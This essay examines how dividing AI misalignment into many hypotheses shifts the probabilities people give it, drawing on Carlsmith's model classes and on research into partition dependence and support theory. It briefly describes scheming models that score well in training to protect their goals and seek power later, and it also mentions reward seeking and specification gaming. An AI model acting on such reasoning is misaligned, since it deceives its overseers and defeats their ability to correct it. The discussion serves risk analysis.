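# How splitting AI misalignment into many hypotheses changes the total probability people give it

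## Misalignment as one hypothesis or many

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its designers would not want it to have. People who study the risks of advanced AI often estimate the probability of misalignment. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gave a probability of about 25% to one form of misalignment in one class of future systems, and said the figure was based on intuition rather than a quantitative model.

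"The AI is misaligned" covers many possible systems, including an AI that wants praise from its users, one that wants control of its own reward, and one that wants to fill the world with paperclips. Someone asking for probabilities can therefore offer misalignment as a single item beside "the AI is aligned", or can list five or twenty unwanted goals and ask about each. The rules of probability give the same total either way, but the total may change when people estimate the probabilities, or when they are set by some formal rules for reasoning without evidence. Psychologists, philosophers of probability and AI researchers can each help explain whether the length of the list should matter and how much it does.

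### Why training leaves several goals open

Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that is rewarded in training for collecting gold coins, in an environment where coins are the only gold objects. An AI that wants gold coins and an AI that wants any gold object would both do well, and nobody watching them in training could tell them apart. Their behavior would differ only when circumstances changed, such as in a new environment where gold cupcakes are easier to get than gold coins. There, the first AI would keep collecting coins while the second took the cupcakes.

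Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its behaviour, which makes rewarded actions more likely but does not determine which internal objective, if any, produces them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AIs with older research on language in apes, points to a large literature on what happens when designers underspecify the reward. Models exploit loopholes in the reward (specification gaming), or they learn a goal that matched the intended one only during training (goal misgeneralisation).

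A person might have three hypotheses about the coin collector: it wants gold coins, it wants gold things of any kind, or it wants something else. Exactly one of these is true, which makes the list a partition. Her credence in each hypothesis is her degree of belief expressed as a probability, say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. "Something else" is the catch-all, which covers every possibility she has not named. If she divides the catch-all into "it wants the reward itself" (0.15) and "something else again" (0.05), the new list is a refinement of the first.

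"The AI is misaligned" is a composite hypothesis, which is true if any of several narrower sub-hypotheses is true. If the designers wanted coins, the sub-hypotheses include that the AI wants gold things in general and that it wants the reward itself. The catch-all, "something else again", may contain goals that the designers would be happy with, such as doing whatever they ask, as well as goals they would not want. A person has to divide it into an acceptable part and an unwanted part before adding up their credence in misalignment, because otherwise the total is undefined.

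### Carlsmith's classes of model

Carlsmith offers a more serious split of the possibilities. He sorts models into four classes by how their goals relate to the training process.

Training saints pursue what he calls the specified goal, which is roughly whatever the training process rewards. In the coin example, that goal is gold coins. Misgeneralized non-training-gamers pursue something else that correlated with the specified goal during training, such as gold things in general. Neither kind of model aims at a good score as such. Reward-on-the-episode seekers understand how training works and value a good score for its own sake within the "episode", the period over which training pushes the model to optimise. Schemers also aim at a good score, but as a means of gaining power later, for themselves or for other AIs, to serve goals that extend beyond the episode. A schemer might value paperclips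 over all time, and collect gold coins now because performing poorly would lead the training process to change its goals.

A rough analogy, adapted from Carlsmith's, is an engineering firm with four engineers. One wants to build the widget the firm asks for. Another prefers a slightly different widget, which the reviewers like just as much. A third loves good performance reviews, and a fourth wants good reviews only because they will eventually bring power. As long as the reviews go on, all four may look like excellent employees.

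These classes are not quite mutually exclusive or exhaustive. An AI could aim at a high score for an instrumental reason unrelated to power, as in Carlsmith's example of a model that wants its designers to get raises. He also expects that real systems may mix the motives, and he assumes throughout that the model has goals at all. For exactly one class to be true, the list needs a rule for assigning mixtures and a catch-all for the remaining cases.

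"Schemer" is also much narrower than "misaligned". Carlsmith thinks models in all four classes can be misaligned and dangerous, and he singles out schemers because they would work hardest to hide it. His 25% is the probability of scheming in a model that is goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level, aware of its own situation, and trained by roughly the methods of 2023. Anyone who accepts that figure and counts schemers as misaligned must, under the same conditions, give misalignment 25% plus whatever probability they give to misaligned models in the other three classes.

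The classes also don't separate aligned models from misaligned ones. A training saint pursues what its designers rewarded, and they may have rewarded the wrong thing. Carlsmith quotes an example from Piper in which human raters would probably prefer an AI's cheerful assurance that it wants to help over a more truthful but odder answer. If training relies on ratings like these, it partly rewards pleasing answers, and a model that faithfully pursues what was rewarded is not the honest assistant its designers wanted. Conversely, if the designers specify the wrong goal, a model may misgeneralize to one they like better.

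So the probability someone gives to misalignment has to come from how likely they think the model is to belong to each class, and how likely they think a member of that class is to be misaligned. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Class | Credence in the class | Chance that a member is misaligned | Credence in a misaligned member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training saint | 0.60 | 10% | 0.06 |
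| Misgeneralized non-training-gamer | 0.20 | 80% | 0.16 |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | 0.12 | 100% | 0.12 |
| Schemer | 0.04 | 100% | 0.04 |
| Something else | 0.04 | 50% | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.40 |

### Why a coherent split leaves the total alone

The last column adds up to the credence in misalignment because probabilities are additive. Write M for "the AI is misaligned", and M1 to Mm for sub-hypotheses of which no two can be true together and of which one must be true if M is. Then

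P(M) = P(M1) + P(M2) + ... + P(Mm).

This principle is hardly controversial. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, include the version for two hypotheses among the axioms that define a probability function: if A and B can't both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B. Applying the axiom again to "M1 or M2" and M3 gives the sum for three hypotheses, and repeating this step gives the sum for all m.

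Suppose the person who made the table splits the schemers by their ultimate goals. She might give 0.01 each to paperclips, staples and happiness, and 0.01 to all other goals combined. Misalignment now takes up eight lines of her list instead of five, but her credence in it is still 0.40. She could also add lines for thumbtacks and erasers, but each new line would take its probability from an existing one, so the average probability per line falls as the list grows.

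She can still revise the probability of one part. If she raises paperclip-schemers to 0.03, the extra 0.02 has to come from other hypotheses. Taking it from the other schemers or the reward-seekers leaves the total for misalignment at 0.40. Taking it from the aligned systems raises the total to 0.42, but then she has changed her view of how likely misalignment is, and she should have a reason for that beyond having written a longer list.

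If her credences are not additive, she can accept a set of bets that loses money whether or not the AI is misaligned. Suppose she says 0.40 when asked about misalignment as a whole but 0.12 for each of the five sub-hypotheses when asked about them one by one, for a total of 0.60. If she bets at these credences, she will buy five tickets for 12 cents each, one for each sub-hypothesis, that return a dollar if that sub-hypothesis is true. She will also sell, for 40 cents, a ticket that returns a dollar if the AI is misaligned in any way. If it is misaligned, she collects a dollar on one of her five tickets and pays a dollar to the buyer of the sixth. If it is aligned, no ticket pays out. Either way, she has spent 60 cents and taken in 40, so she loses 20 cents. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) traces arguments of this type, known as Dutch book arguments, to Ramsey and de Finetti.

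Additivity does not determine what the total should be. Someone who gives misalignment a probability of 0.05 and someone who gives it 0.95 can both be coherent, however many parts they split it into.

### Splitting a hypothesis and discovering a new one

All of this assumes that the person had considered every possibility from the start. Often she has not, and she may then learn something from a longer list. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the difference with a filmgoer who has been wondering whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy. She may notice that its language could be easy or difficult, which divides the possibilities she already had (refinement). Or she may realize that the film could be a drama, which means her list of genres was incomplete (expansion).

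The same contrast applies to the coin collector. Suppose someone has thought of only two goals, gold coins at 0.6 and gold things in general at 0.4, with no catch-all. Her credence in misalignment is 0.4. She then learns that a model might come to value the reward itself, and gives that a credence of 0.25. If she reduces her other credences in proportion, coins fall to 0.45 and gold things to 0.30, so her credence in misalignment rises to 0.55. This change is coherent. If she had instead learned of a new goal that the designers would welcome, and given it the same 0.25, her credence in misalignment would have fallen to 0.30.

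The economists Karni and Vierø proposed that the probabilities of the old hypotheses should shrink in proportion, a rule they called Reverse Bayesianism, but this is disputed. Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule when the new idea doesn't affect how the old hypotheses compare, but reject it as a general requirement. They argue that even dividing existing possibilities more finely can break it. In their example, a filmgoer thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded. Once she notices that films differ in the difficulty of their language, she expects an easy one. Because she associates easy language with thrillers, the new distinction supplies a missing step in her reasoning and makes her more confident that the film will be a thriller. Similarly, someone who notices for the first time that an AI's goals might reach beyond the training episode could have good reason to change her credence in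 misalignment as a whole.

Other critics find different faults with the rule. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction of it gives the right results. Schipper (2025) shows that a person who is even slightly unsure of her starting probabilities may drop them entirely when she becomes aware of a new event, and so appear to violate the rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, thinks that theorists need an account of how the set of possibilities changes before they can say how credences should change in response. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* concludes that rationality constrains the response to a newly noticed possibility considerably less than the response to new evidence.

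A catch-all hypothesis lets a person set probability aside in advance for goals she has not thought of. If she already gives 0.15 to "some other unwanted goal" and then learns about reward-seeking, she can move 0.12 of that to the new hypothesis without changing her total. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can set such a number sensibly. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person can make good sense of "everything I have not thought of", since she would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities to know what is left over. De Canson replies that one can know a good deal about a catch-all without knowing what is in it. For example, someone whose friend loves experimental literature can reasonably expect a gift from that friend to be neither a novel nor a book of poems. This reply seems at least partly right for AI goals, because a person who knows the record of specification gaming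 has grounds for reserving a fair amount of probability, even if the exact amount is hard to defend.

A higher total after a longer list is not necessarily a mistake. The rise is incoherent if the person had already counted all the listed goals as ways of being misaligned and already knew the distinctions between them. If some of the goals or distinctions were new to her, the rise may be a reasonable response to what she has learned. Her two totals look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires finding out what she had in mind before she saw the list.

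### Three questions about the list

In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller distinguish the observation that people's answers vary with how a question is framed from the issue of whether the choice of representation should matter to a reasoner at all. Misalignment raises a third issue, about the AI systems themselves, which should be kept separate from these two.

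In psychology experiments, people who assign probabilities to the items on a list drift toward giving each item an equal share. These experiments have been about subjects other than AI goals, so applying their results to misalignment is an inference.

Even a reasoner with no psychological biases would face this problem when assigning probabilities without evidence either way. The principle of indifference gives equal probability to possibilities that nothing favours, so the result depends on how the possibilities are listed. In Halpern and Koller's example, an object is "colorful" with probability 1/2 if that is the only property under consideration. If "colorful" means red, blue or green, and all eight combinations of the three count equally, the probability is 7/8.

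Whether a trained system is more likely to have one kind of goal than another depends on the data, the reward and how the training process searches, not on how the question is worded. Carlsmith's counting argument starts from the great variety of goals that would motivate scheming, and it is meant to be about the goals that training could produce rather than the names people have for them.

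## The pull toward equal shares

A person who has to assign probabilities to a list of things she knows little about can start by giving every item the same probability, such as 50% each for two items or 10% each for ten. This even division, 1/n for each of n items, is called the ignorance prior. People usually know something about the items and adjust the numbers, but Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, surmise that they adjust too little. If so, their answers depend on how many items someone chose to put on the list.

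### Adjusting too little

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone would give misalignment a probability of 20% if the form of the list had no effect on her, and that she always stops halfway between the equal share and her own view. If the list has two items, "aligned" and "misaligned", she starts misalignment at 50%, moves halfway to 20%, and reports 35%. If it has one item for aligned systems and four for different unwanted goals, those four start with a combined 80%, and she reports a total of 50% for misalignment. If it has one item for misalignment and four for different kinds of aligned system, misalignment starts at 20%, which already matches her view, so she reports 20%.

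Her opinion about AI is the same in all three cases. The difference between her answers is an example of partition dependence, a change in the probability given to the same event when the list of alternatives is divided differently. If Fox and Clemen are right about the process, the total for misalignment rises when misaligned systems make up a larger share of the items, not simply when the list gets longer. That share tends to grow if someone writes down twenty unwanted goals and leaves "aligned" as a single item.

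### Two lists of business schools

Fox and Clemen tested this especially cleanly in an experiment with MBA students, which Benjamin (2018) describes in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*. The students estimated the probability that different business schools would come first in the next *Business Week* ranking. Some students had six items to consider: Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford, Wharton, and none of the above. Others had only two, Wharton and a single item covering Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford and any other school. The median probability for Wharton was 30% with the six-item list and 60% with the two-item list.

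An even division would have given Wharton 17% on the long list and 50% on the short one. Both groups gave higher figures, presumably because they thought Wharton had a good chance. But they went above the even shares by similar amounts, 13 and 10 points, so nearly all of the gap between those shares remained.

"Some school other than Wharton" is a composite hypothesis, like misalignment. If each student's answers added up to 100%, the median probability for it was 40% when it was listed on one line and 70% when it was split across five.

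Earlier researchers had found similar effects with fault trees, which are lists of the ways something can go wrong, and had explained them differently. Some thought naming a possibility brings it to mind more easily and so makes it seem more likely. Others thought people were unsure what a broad category covered, or took the list as a hint about what the questioner expected. Ease of recall probably doesn't explain the business-school result, because both groups read the same names. Confusion about the category also seems unlikely, because "any school except Wharton" seems clear.

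A hint from the questioner is harder to rule out as an explanation. A student who sees Wharton on one line and every other school on the other might reasonably infer that the questioner considers Wharton the favorite. Fox and Clemen claim only that the older explanations cannot fully account for partition dependence, so some of the 30-point difference may still come from such inferences.

They report five studies. In the first two, they found partition dependence both for distinct events and for continuous quantities, where the questioner has to divide a range of values into intervals. Benjamin describes an older example from a study that Olson published in 1976. Olson asked undergraduates to consider a region with 100 births a day and estimate the share of days on which the number of boys would fall into each of 11 intervals. The median answer for the lowest interval was 1% when that interval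 was 0 to 5 boys and 3% when it was "fewer than 46", although the true figure rose from practically zero to 18%.

Olson's students seem to have had a rough shape in mind, high in the middle and low at both ends, and to have applied it to whatever intervals they saw. They weren't dividing the total evenly, since that would have given the lowest interval 9%. Their answers still show partition dependence, but they suggest that equal shares are only one of the patterns a list can produce.

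In their third and fourth studies, Fox and Clemen found that the bias gets smaller as people know more about the subject. In the fifth, they found it among top experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from other people. According to Benjamin, splitting an event typically moves such experts less than it moves everyone else, so skill with probabilities also seems to reduce the bias somewhat. AI researchers may know a great deal about training methods, but the knowledge they would need here is about which goals a future system would acquire, and they have little direct evidence about that.

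### When the wording supplies the list

The wording of a question can pull people toward equal shares even when they don't see a list. In experiments published in 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked about the same event and changed only the wording. They asked some participants for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week. That wording suggests two possibilities, that it will be and that it won't, and an ignorance prior of 1/2. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities and an ignorance prior of 1/7.

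On this question and two like it, one about a lacrosse title and one about a stock, people gave higher answers under the yes-or-no wording. Under the which-one wording, 49% of answers matched an equal share among the candidates, compared with 19% under the yes-or-no wording. In another study, participants had some information about a job applicant because they read part of her recommendation letter. The median probability that she would get an offer was 40% under the yes-or-no wording and 23% under the wording that compared her with the other applicants.

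Which-one questions might simply make people give lower numbers, which would also explain these results. Fox and Rottenstreich therefore included a question for which they predicted the opposite effect. They asked how likely the warmest day of the week was to be a weekday. A yes-or-no wording suggests 1/2, but a wording that brings all seven days to mind suggests 5/7, or 71%, because five of them are weekdays. The average answer was 61% with the yes-or-no wording and 72% with the other.

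The weekday question is also the closest of these to the problem of misalignment. "A weekday" covers five possibilities and "the weekend" covers two, and people gave the larger group more probability when the wording led them to count its members. That is sensible for days of the week, because no day is more likely than another to be the warmest. The discussion of indifference covers whether goals should be counted in the same way.

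The 2003 studies described here were small, with 353 participants in total and only 42 for the weekday question. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of the five original studies with 603 Americans recruited online. It was a registered replication, so reviewers assessed the plan before the researchers collected the data. Each participant answered all the questions in random order, either all in the yes-or-no wording or all in the which-one wording.

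The table gives the median answers from 2025, with the yes-or-no wording first in each pair. The effect size is the absolute difference between the two groups' average answers, divided by the typical spread of the answers. Ding and Feldman had to reconstruct the 2003 values from the statistics in the original article, which pooled the first three questions.

| Event | Equal share suggested by each wording | Median answer in 2025 | Effect size in 2003 | Effect size in 2025 |
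|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% / 14% | 23.75% / 15% | 0.55 (pooled) | 0.25 |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse scoring title | 50% / 14% | 20% / 15% | 0.55 (pooled) | 0.15 |
| IBM rises more than 29 other stocks | 50% / 3% | 10% / 5% | 0.55 (pooled) | 0.08 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% / 71% | 60% / 71% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| The applicant gets a job offer | 50% / 10% | 70% / 50% | 0.47 | 0.40 |

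The effect replicated at about half its original size for the hottest day and the weekday, and at nearly its original size for the job offer. The lacrosse result is less certain because it passed only one of Ding and Feldman's two statistical tests. They found no reliable difference for the stock question. The medians differed in the predicted direction, but the averages were 20% and 18%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

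The 2025 study also found no effect in the one task that asked for a choice instead of a number. Participants could take $10 for certain or gamble on winning $50 if one particular stock rose more than the 29 others in the Dow Jones index. The gamble is worth more than $10 on average only if that stock's chance is above 20%, so it should tempt someone who starts from a probability of 1/2 much more than someone who starts from 1/30. In 2003, 23% of people gambled under the yes-or-no wording and 11% under the other wording. In 2025, the figures were 21% and 24%.

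Ding and Feldman suggest that financial judgments may work differently, since both failures involved stock prices. This seems doubtful, because a market experiment described below found its largest effect for financial events.

The choice task may also have failed because participants were paid differently. Fox and Rottenstreich told participants that some of them would be paid according to their choices, while Ding and Feldman paid everyone a flat fee.

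The order of the questions may have mattered too. Among the minority who answered the stock question first, the averages were 22% under the yes-or-no wording and 14% under the other wording. Only one of the two tests met the strict threshold that Ding and Feldman set for this analysis, and they concluded that any effect of order was probably very small.

Ding and Feldman call their replication mostly successful. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, from an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The evidence supports a real effect that varies a lot between questions and is usually weaker than the one reported in 2003.

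The 2025 data also show that a questioner doesn't fully control which possibilities people consider. Even under the yes-or-no wording of the hottest-day question, 34% of participants gave an answer within about five points of 1/7, and only 19% gave one that close to 1/2. Many participants had apparently thought of the seven days on their own. Someone who answers a single question about misalignment may likewise be counting several unwanted goals, and two people who read the same question may count different ones.

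Checking that a person's probabilities add up to 100% would not reveal the problem. Ding and Feldman asked each participant for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it wouldn't, and the sum was generally about 100%, whichever wording people saw. Asking for a range does not solve the problem either. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found partition dependence in people's lower and upper probabilities in two studies.

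### Ten flips of a coin

Nobody knows the correct probability that a given business school will top a ranking, so we can't easily tell which of the students' answers were further off. For coin flips, the correct probabilities can be calculated. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin asked 104 adults, and then 308 undergraduates, how often ten flips of a fair coin would produce each possible number of heads. Every participant answered in four formats.

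Three of the formats presented all the outcomes together and required the answers to add up to 100%. The shortest list had three items: 0 to 4 heads, 5 heads, and 6 to 10 heads. The next had five items: 0 to 3, 4, 5, 6, and 7 to 10 heads. The longest listed each number from 0 to 10 separately. In the remaining format, participants answered eleven separate questions, one for each number of heads, and their answers did not have to add up to 100%.

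The chance of getting 0 to 4 heads is 386/1024, or 37.7%. The table below adds up the average answers Benjamin reports for those outcomes.

| Format | Total if every item got an equal share | Adults | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three items | 33.3% | 33.9% | 34.0% |
| Five items | 40.0% | 39.8% | 34.2% |
| Eleven items | 45.5% | 41.8% | 35.9% |
| Eleven separate questions | 250% | 164.8% | 65.8% |

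The adults' totals follow the equal shares closely in the first three rows. The undergraduates' totals rise by less than two points, which brings them closer to the correct answer. A finer list can therefore improve an estimate if the equal share on the shorter list is too low.

The lists in this study also split low and high numbers of heads in the same way, so adding lines did not change the balance between them very much. The probability of exactly 5 heads, which is 24.6%, gives a sharper test because that outcome had its own line in every format. As the number of alternatives fell from eleven to five to three, the adults' average answer rose from 20.0% to 28.1% to 36.2%, and it reached 39.4% when they considered the outcome in a separate question. The undergraduates' averages for the same four formats were 28.3%, 32.1%, 32.9% and 34.3%. Forgetting can hardly explain these increases, since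 people know that ten flips can produce any number of heads from 0 to 10.

The separate questions produced by far the largest errors. People probably saw two possibilities in each question, that number of heads or some other, and so gave answers closer to 1/2. On average, the adults gave an 18% chance of getting no heads, which happens about once in a thousand tries. Their answers to all eleven questions added up to 345%, and the undergraduates' to 165%. Asking about unwanted AI goals one at a time and adding up the answers risks the same inflation, particularly if most of the goals are unlikely.

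A single yes-or-no question about a rare event may have this problem too. Benjamin discusses a survey by Viscusi, published in 1990, that asked how many of 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoke. The average answer was 42.6, which Benjamin considers a dramatic overestimate. He notes that the question divides the outcomes into two, getting lung cancer and not getting it, which would be expected to push the answer up. This explanation is plausible, but the survey result comes from only one form of the question, so we can't tell from it how much of the error the form caused.

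People's own beliefs still affect their answers, even when those beliefs are mistaken. In another task, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin divided the outcomes of 1,000 coin flips into five ranges with roughly equal chances, so a complete pull toward equal shares would have produced nearly correct answers of 20% each. Participants instead gave about 26% and 27% to the two extreme ranges, 21% to the middle one, and 13% and 14% to the ranges in between.

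### Markets with money at stake

Unlike people filling in a questionnaire, traders in a prediction market can lose money by being careless. They buy and sell claims that pay out only if a certain event occurs, so the price of a claim that pays one dollar can serve as an estimate of the event's probability. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer, Fox and colleagues (2013) looked for partition dependence in two market experiments and two sets of data from real markets.

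In a laboratory experiment, 192 people traded claims on financial, sporting and weather events. According to a summary in The Journalist's Resource, the researchers divided the range of outcomes for each event into four intervals. They then merged the two lowest intervals for one group of traders and the two highest for another, so each group traded three claims on each event.

One outcome was the temperature in the German city of Münster. When traders had separate claims for 20 to 23.9 degrees Celsius and for 24 degrees or more, the average prices were 0.354 and 0.496, which add up to 0.85. When a single claim covered everything from 20 degrees up, its average price was 0.707. Across all the events, the separate claims together cost an average of 0.267 more than the merged claim for finance, 0.229 more for sports and 0.149 more for weather.

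Traders who knew nothing and divided the total evenly would have priced the two separate claims at a combined 2/3 and the merged claim at 1/3, a gap of 0.333. The actual gaps were 45% to 80% of that.

In the other experiment, 456 participants traded claims on the basketball playoffs and the soccer World Cup over several weeks in 2006. In an example from Caltech, where Camerer works, one group could trade separate claims on the Miami Heat winning 4 to 7 playoff games and 8 to 11 games, while another had a single claim on 4 to 11. The separate claims again sold for more in total. The traders' stated probabilities showed the same pattern, with median gaps of 0.20 for basketball and 0.15 for soccer.

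Like the MBA students, traders in this experiment might have taken a hint from the options they were given. They could suppose that the organizers had chosen intervals they thought equally likely, and price the claims accordingly. To guard against this, the researchers told each group which claims the other groups were trading. According to Benjamin, the price differences still persisted for the eight weeks of the experiment.

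The evidence from real markets is less direct, because nobody assigned the traders to different lists. Sonnemann and colleagues examined 153 markets run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, in which traders bet on economic statistics. The prices predicted the statistics adequately but leaned toward equal probabilities for all the listed ranges. In records of 6.3 million racehorse starts, bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses were running, as they would if they started from an equal share for each horse. Sonnemann and colleagues accept that a specialized theory might explain any one of their four results, but argue that no single alternative explains all four.

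So the prospect of profit does not eliminate partition dependence. It may reduce it, but the experiments varied the list and not the pay, so they cannot show by how much. Each group also traded only its own version, so nobody could profit from a difference in price between the two. In a market that offered both, traders could buy the merged claim and sell the separate ones for a sure profit, as in a Dutch book, and their trades would push the prices together.

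## Named and forgotten possibilities

A list of hypotheses also works as a reminder. Someone who reads "the AI wants control of its own reward" will consider that possibility, even if she would never have thought of it herself. If the list leaves it out, its probability belongs in the catch-all, "something else", but she will include it there only if she thinks of it or leaves room for possibilities she hasn't thought of. Otherwise, she will give the catch-all too little probability and the named hypotheses too much.

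This second mechanism depends on which possibilities a list names, while the pull toward equal shares depends on how many items the list has. In many experiments both would push the answers in the same direction, which makes them hard to tell apart.

### A car that won't start

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a complex system might fail. A tree starts from the failure and branches into broad kinds of cause, with more specific causes under each branch. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein varied the structure of a tree for the event "a car fails to start" to see whether people's estimates would change.

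Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged under each main branch of a fault tree. The full tree had seven main branches: low battery charge, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". A second group of mechanics saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. Removing branches doesn't change why cars fail to start, so the second group should have put all the cases from the missing branches under "all other problems".

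Mechanics whose tree lacked three branches moved about half of those branches' cases to "all other problems". Suppose, with invented numbers, that mechanics with the full tree put 35 cases under those three branches and 5 under "all other problems". Mechanics with the shorter tree should then have put 40 cases under "all other problems", but moving only half of the 35 would give 22 or 23. They would put the other 17 or 18 under the branches they could still see. When Fischhoff and colleagues gave the task to people who weren't mechanics, the shortfall was much greater.

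Psychologists later called this pruning bias. Ofir studied it again in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* and found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still adjusted too little.

The two groups' estimates in the fault-tree comparison can't both be right, but the comparison doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Mechanics who saw the full tree may have attributed too many cases to vandalism because it had its own branch.

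### Why the catch-all gets too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the shortfall in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*: ease of recall, uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs under, and trust that whoever drew the tree included every important cause. To tell these apart, they varied how believable the cover story was and separately examined which causes people could think of themselves.

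Trusting the tree is fairly reasonable for cars, because people have repaired them for a long time and know the common faults. A similar tree would be a poor guide to AI goals. No one has a record of which goals powerful AI systems end up with, so the list's writer may have forgotten as many possibilities as its reader.

A bias toward equal shares could produce the fault-tree result even if people forgot nothing. Cutting a list from seven items to four raises the equal share for "all other problems" from 14% to 25%, however common the missing faults are. If those faults account for more than 11% of cases, people who start from equal shares and adjust too little will tend to underestimate the catch-all. Fox and Clemen concluded that this bias explains the pattern across many settings, according to Benjamin. Mechanics did better than other people, but this doesn't show which explanation is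 right, because knowledge also reduces the pull toward equal shares.

Which list we should trust depends on why splitting changes the total. Benjamin points out that if a description makes people forget some of the possibilities, the description is at fault. A fuller list would then improve their answers, and a higher total for misalignment would be at least partly a correction. If people instead drift toward giving each possibility an equal share, every list distorts their answers, and a longer one may distort them more.

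### Judging the description instead of the event

Tversky and Koehler developed a general account of these effects in *Support Theory* (1994). Their central idea is that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. For example, "the AI wants something its designers would not want" and "the AI wants praise, or control of its own reward, or something else its designers would not want" describe the same event, so they have the same probability. But people may think of more reasons to believe the second, and so judge it more likely.

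The theory calls the strength of this evidence "support". People judge how likely a hypothesis is by comparing its support with that of the alternative. Replacing the description of an event with a list of its parts, which psychologists call unpacking, usually adds support. It can remind people of parts they had forgotten and make them think harder about parts they already knew. *Support Theory* also predicts that unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of the hypothesis, and its experiments confirm this. Listing different kinds of aligned system should therefore make misalignment seem less likely.

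A questioner can unpack an event in two ways. She can name its parts but still ask for a single probability, as in "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" instead of "homicide", or she can ask for the probability of each part and add them up. In Rottenstreich and Tversky's 1997 version of the theory, naming the parts tends to raise the total, and judging them separately tends to raise it further. Someone surveying people about AI could mention a few unwanted goals when explaining what misalignment means, or could ask for the probability of each one.

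Tversky and Koehler tested the effect of separate judgments by asking undergraduates about causes of death. Benjamin reports that the students estimated, on average, that natural causes account for 56% of deaths. When the researchers asked instead about three parts of that category, the average estimates were 18% for heart disease, 20% for cancer and 29% for other natural causes, which add up to 67%. Giving the parts a higher total than the whole is called subadditivity.

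The students still gave the catch-all some weight, estimating more deaths from "other natural causes" than from either of the named diseases. The 11-point gap may be smaller than it would be for a question about a single case, because the deaths question was about frequencies, and Tversky and Koehler found that subadditivity is stronger when people judge probabilities. Questions about AI risk are usually about the probability of something that will happen once or not at all.

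Physicians show the same pattern in their own field. In several surveys published in 1995, Redelmeier, Koehler, Liberman and Tversky described a patient's examination and asked physicians for the probabilities of various diagnoses or outcomes. The physicians gave a higher total when the researchers had divided a possibility into parts. *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) reports that this research found the effect even for a good outcome, with survival seeming more likely when the ways a patient might survive were listed. It also cites similar findings on financial audits, product failures and trial verdicts.

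### Random error as a rival explanation

The probabilities people give the parts might add up to too much even if people forget nothing and their estimates don't depend on how an event is described. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) suggests that people estimate a probability by counting cases in memory and sometimes miscount.

Suppose someone remembers 100 cases and has a 5% chance of misjudging whether an event occurred in each one. If the event occurred in 4 of them, she will on average count 3.8 of those correctly. She will also wrongly count 4.8 of the other 96, which gives an estimate of 8.6%. Her errors inflate the estimate because she has 96 chances to add a case by mistake and only 4 chances to miss one.

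If she judges five such events separately, and no two of them ever occurred together, her estimates will add up to 43%. If she judges them as a single event, which occurred in 20 of the 100 cases, her average estimate will be 23%. In general, with n parts and an error rate of d, the estimates for the parts add up to (n - 1)d more than the estimate for the whole. Here that is 4 times 5%, or 20 percentage points. Even at an error rate of 1%, separate estimates for twenty events would add up to 19 points more than a single estimate for all of them.

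For an event and its opposite, the errors cancel. She would give 23% to an event that occurred in 20 of the cases and 77% to its not occurring, which add up to 100%. Costello and Watts point out that support theory needs a separate assumption to get this result. They also tested their account on combinations of events. Random errors of this kind should cancel out, so a person's probabilities for A and for B should have the same total, on average, as her probabilities for "A and B" and for "A or B". In two experiments, the average difference between the two totals was close to zero, even though the individual estimates were biased.

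This is good evidence that error contributes to subadditivity. Error could also explain part of the fault-tree result, because mechanics with the full tree made four estimates where the others made one. But nobody can estimate the probability of a misaligned AI by counting similar cases in memory. Costello and Watts allow for other sources of error, so their account may still apply, but there is less reason to expect errors of the same size and form in estimates about AI.

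### When naming examples lowers the total

Adding up random errors does not easily explain why people give one event different probabilities under two descriptions. In 2004, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues reported that people gave death from "any disease" a probability of 55%, but gave death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" 40%. Both phrases cover every disease, and people gave a single answer for each, so random errors should have affected both answers equally. A bias toward equal shares also does not explain why naming three diseases would lower the total by 15 percentage points.

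According to Benjamin, Sloman and colleagues explain this by saying that these diseases are not typical examples. Someone who reads "any disease" may think first of heart disease and cancer. Someone who reads the longer phrase thinks about pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, which draw her attention away from the diseases that would have made the category seem likely. "Any other disease" still covers heart disease and cancer, but she gives them too little weight. People underestimate the catch-all for much the same reason as in the fault-tree experiment, but this time the total falls.

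This is the clearest sign that recall and attention themselves affect the estimate. It also means that unpacking a category into good examples makes it seem more likely, while unpacking it into weak ones can make it seem less likely, even when the catch-all includes everything else.

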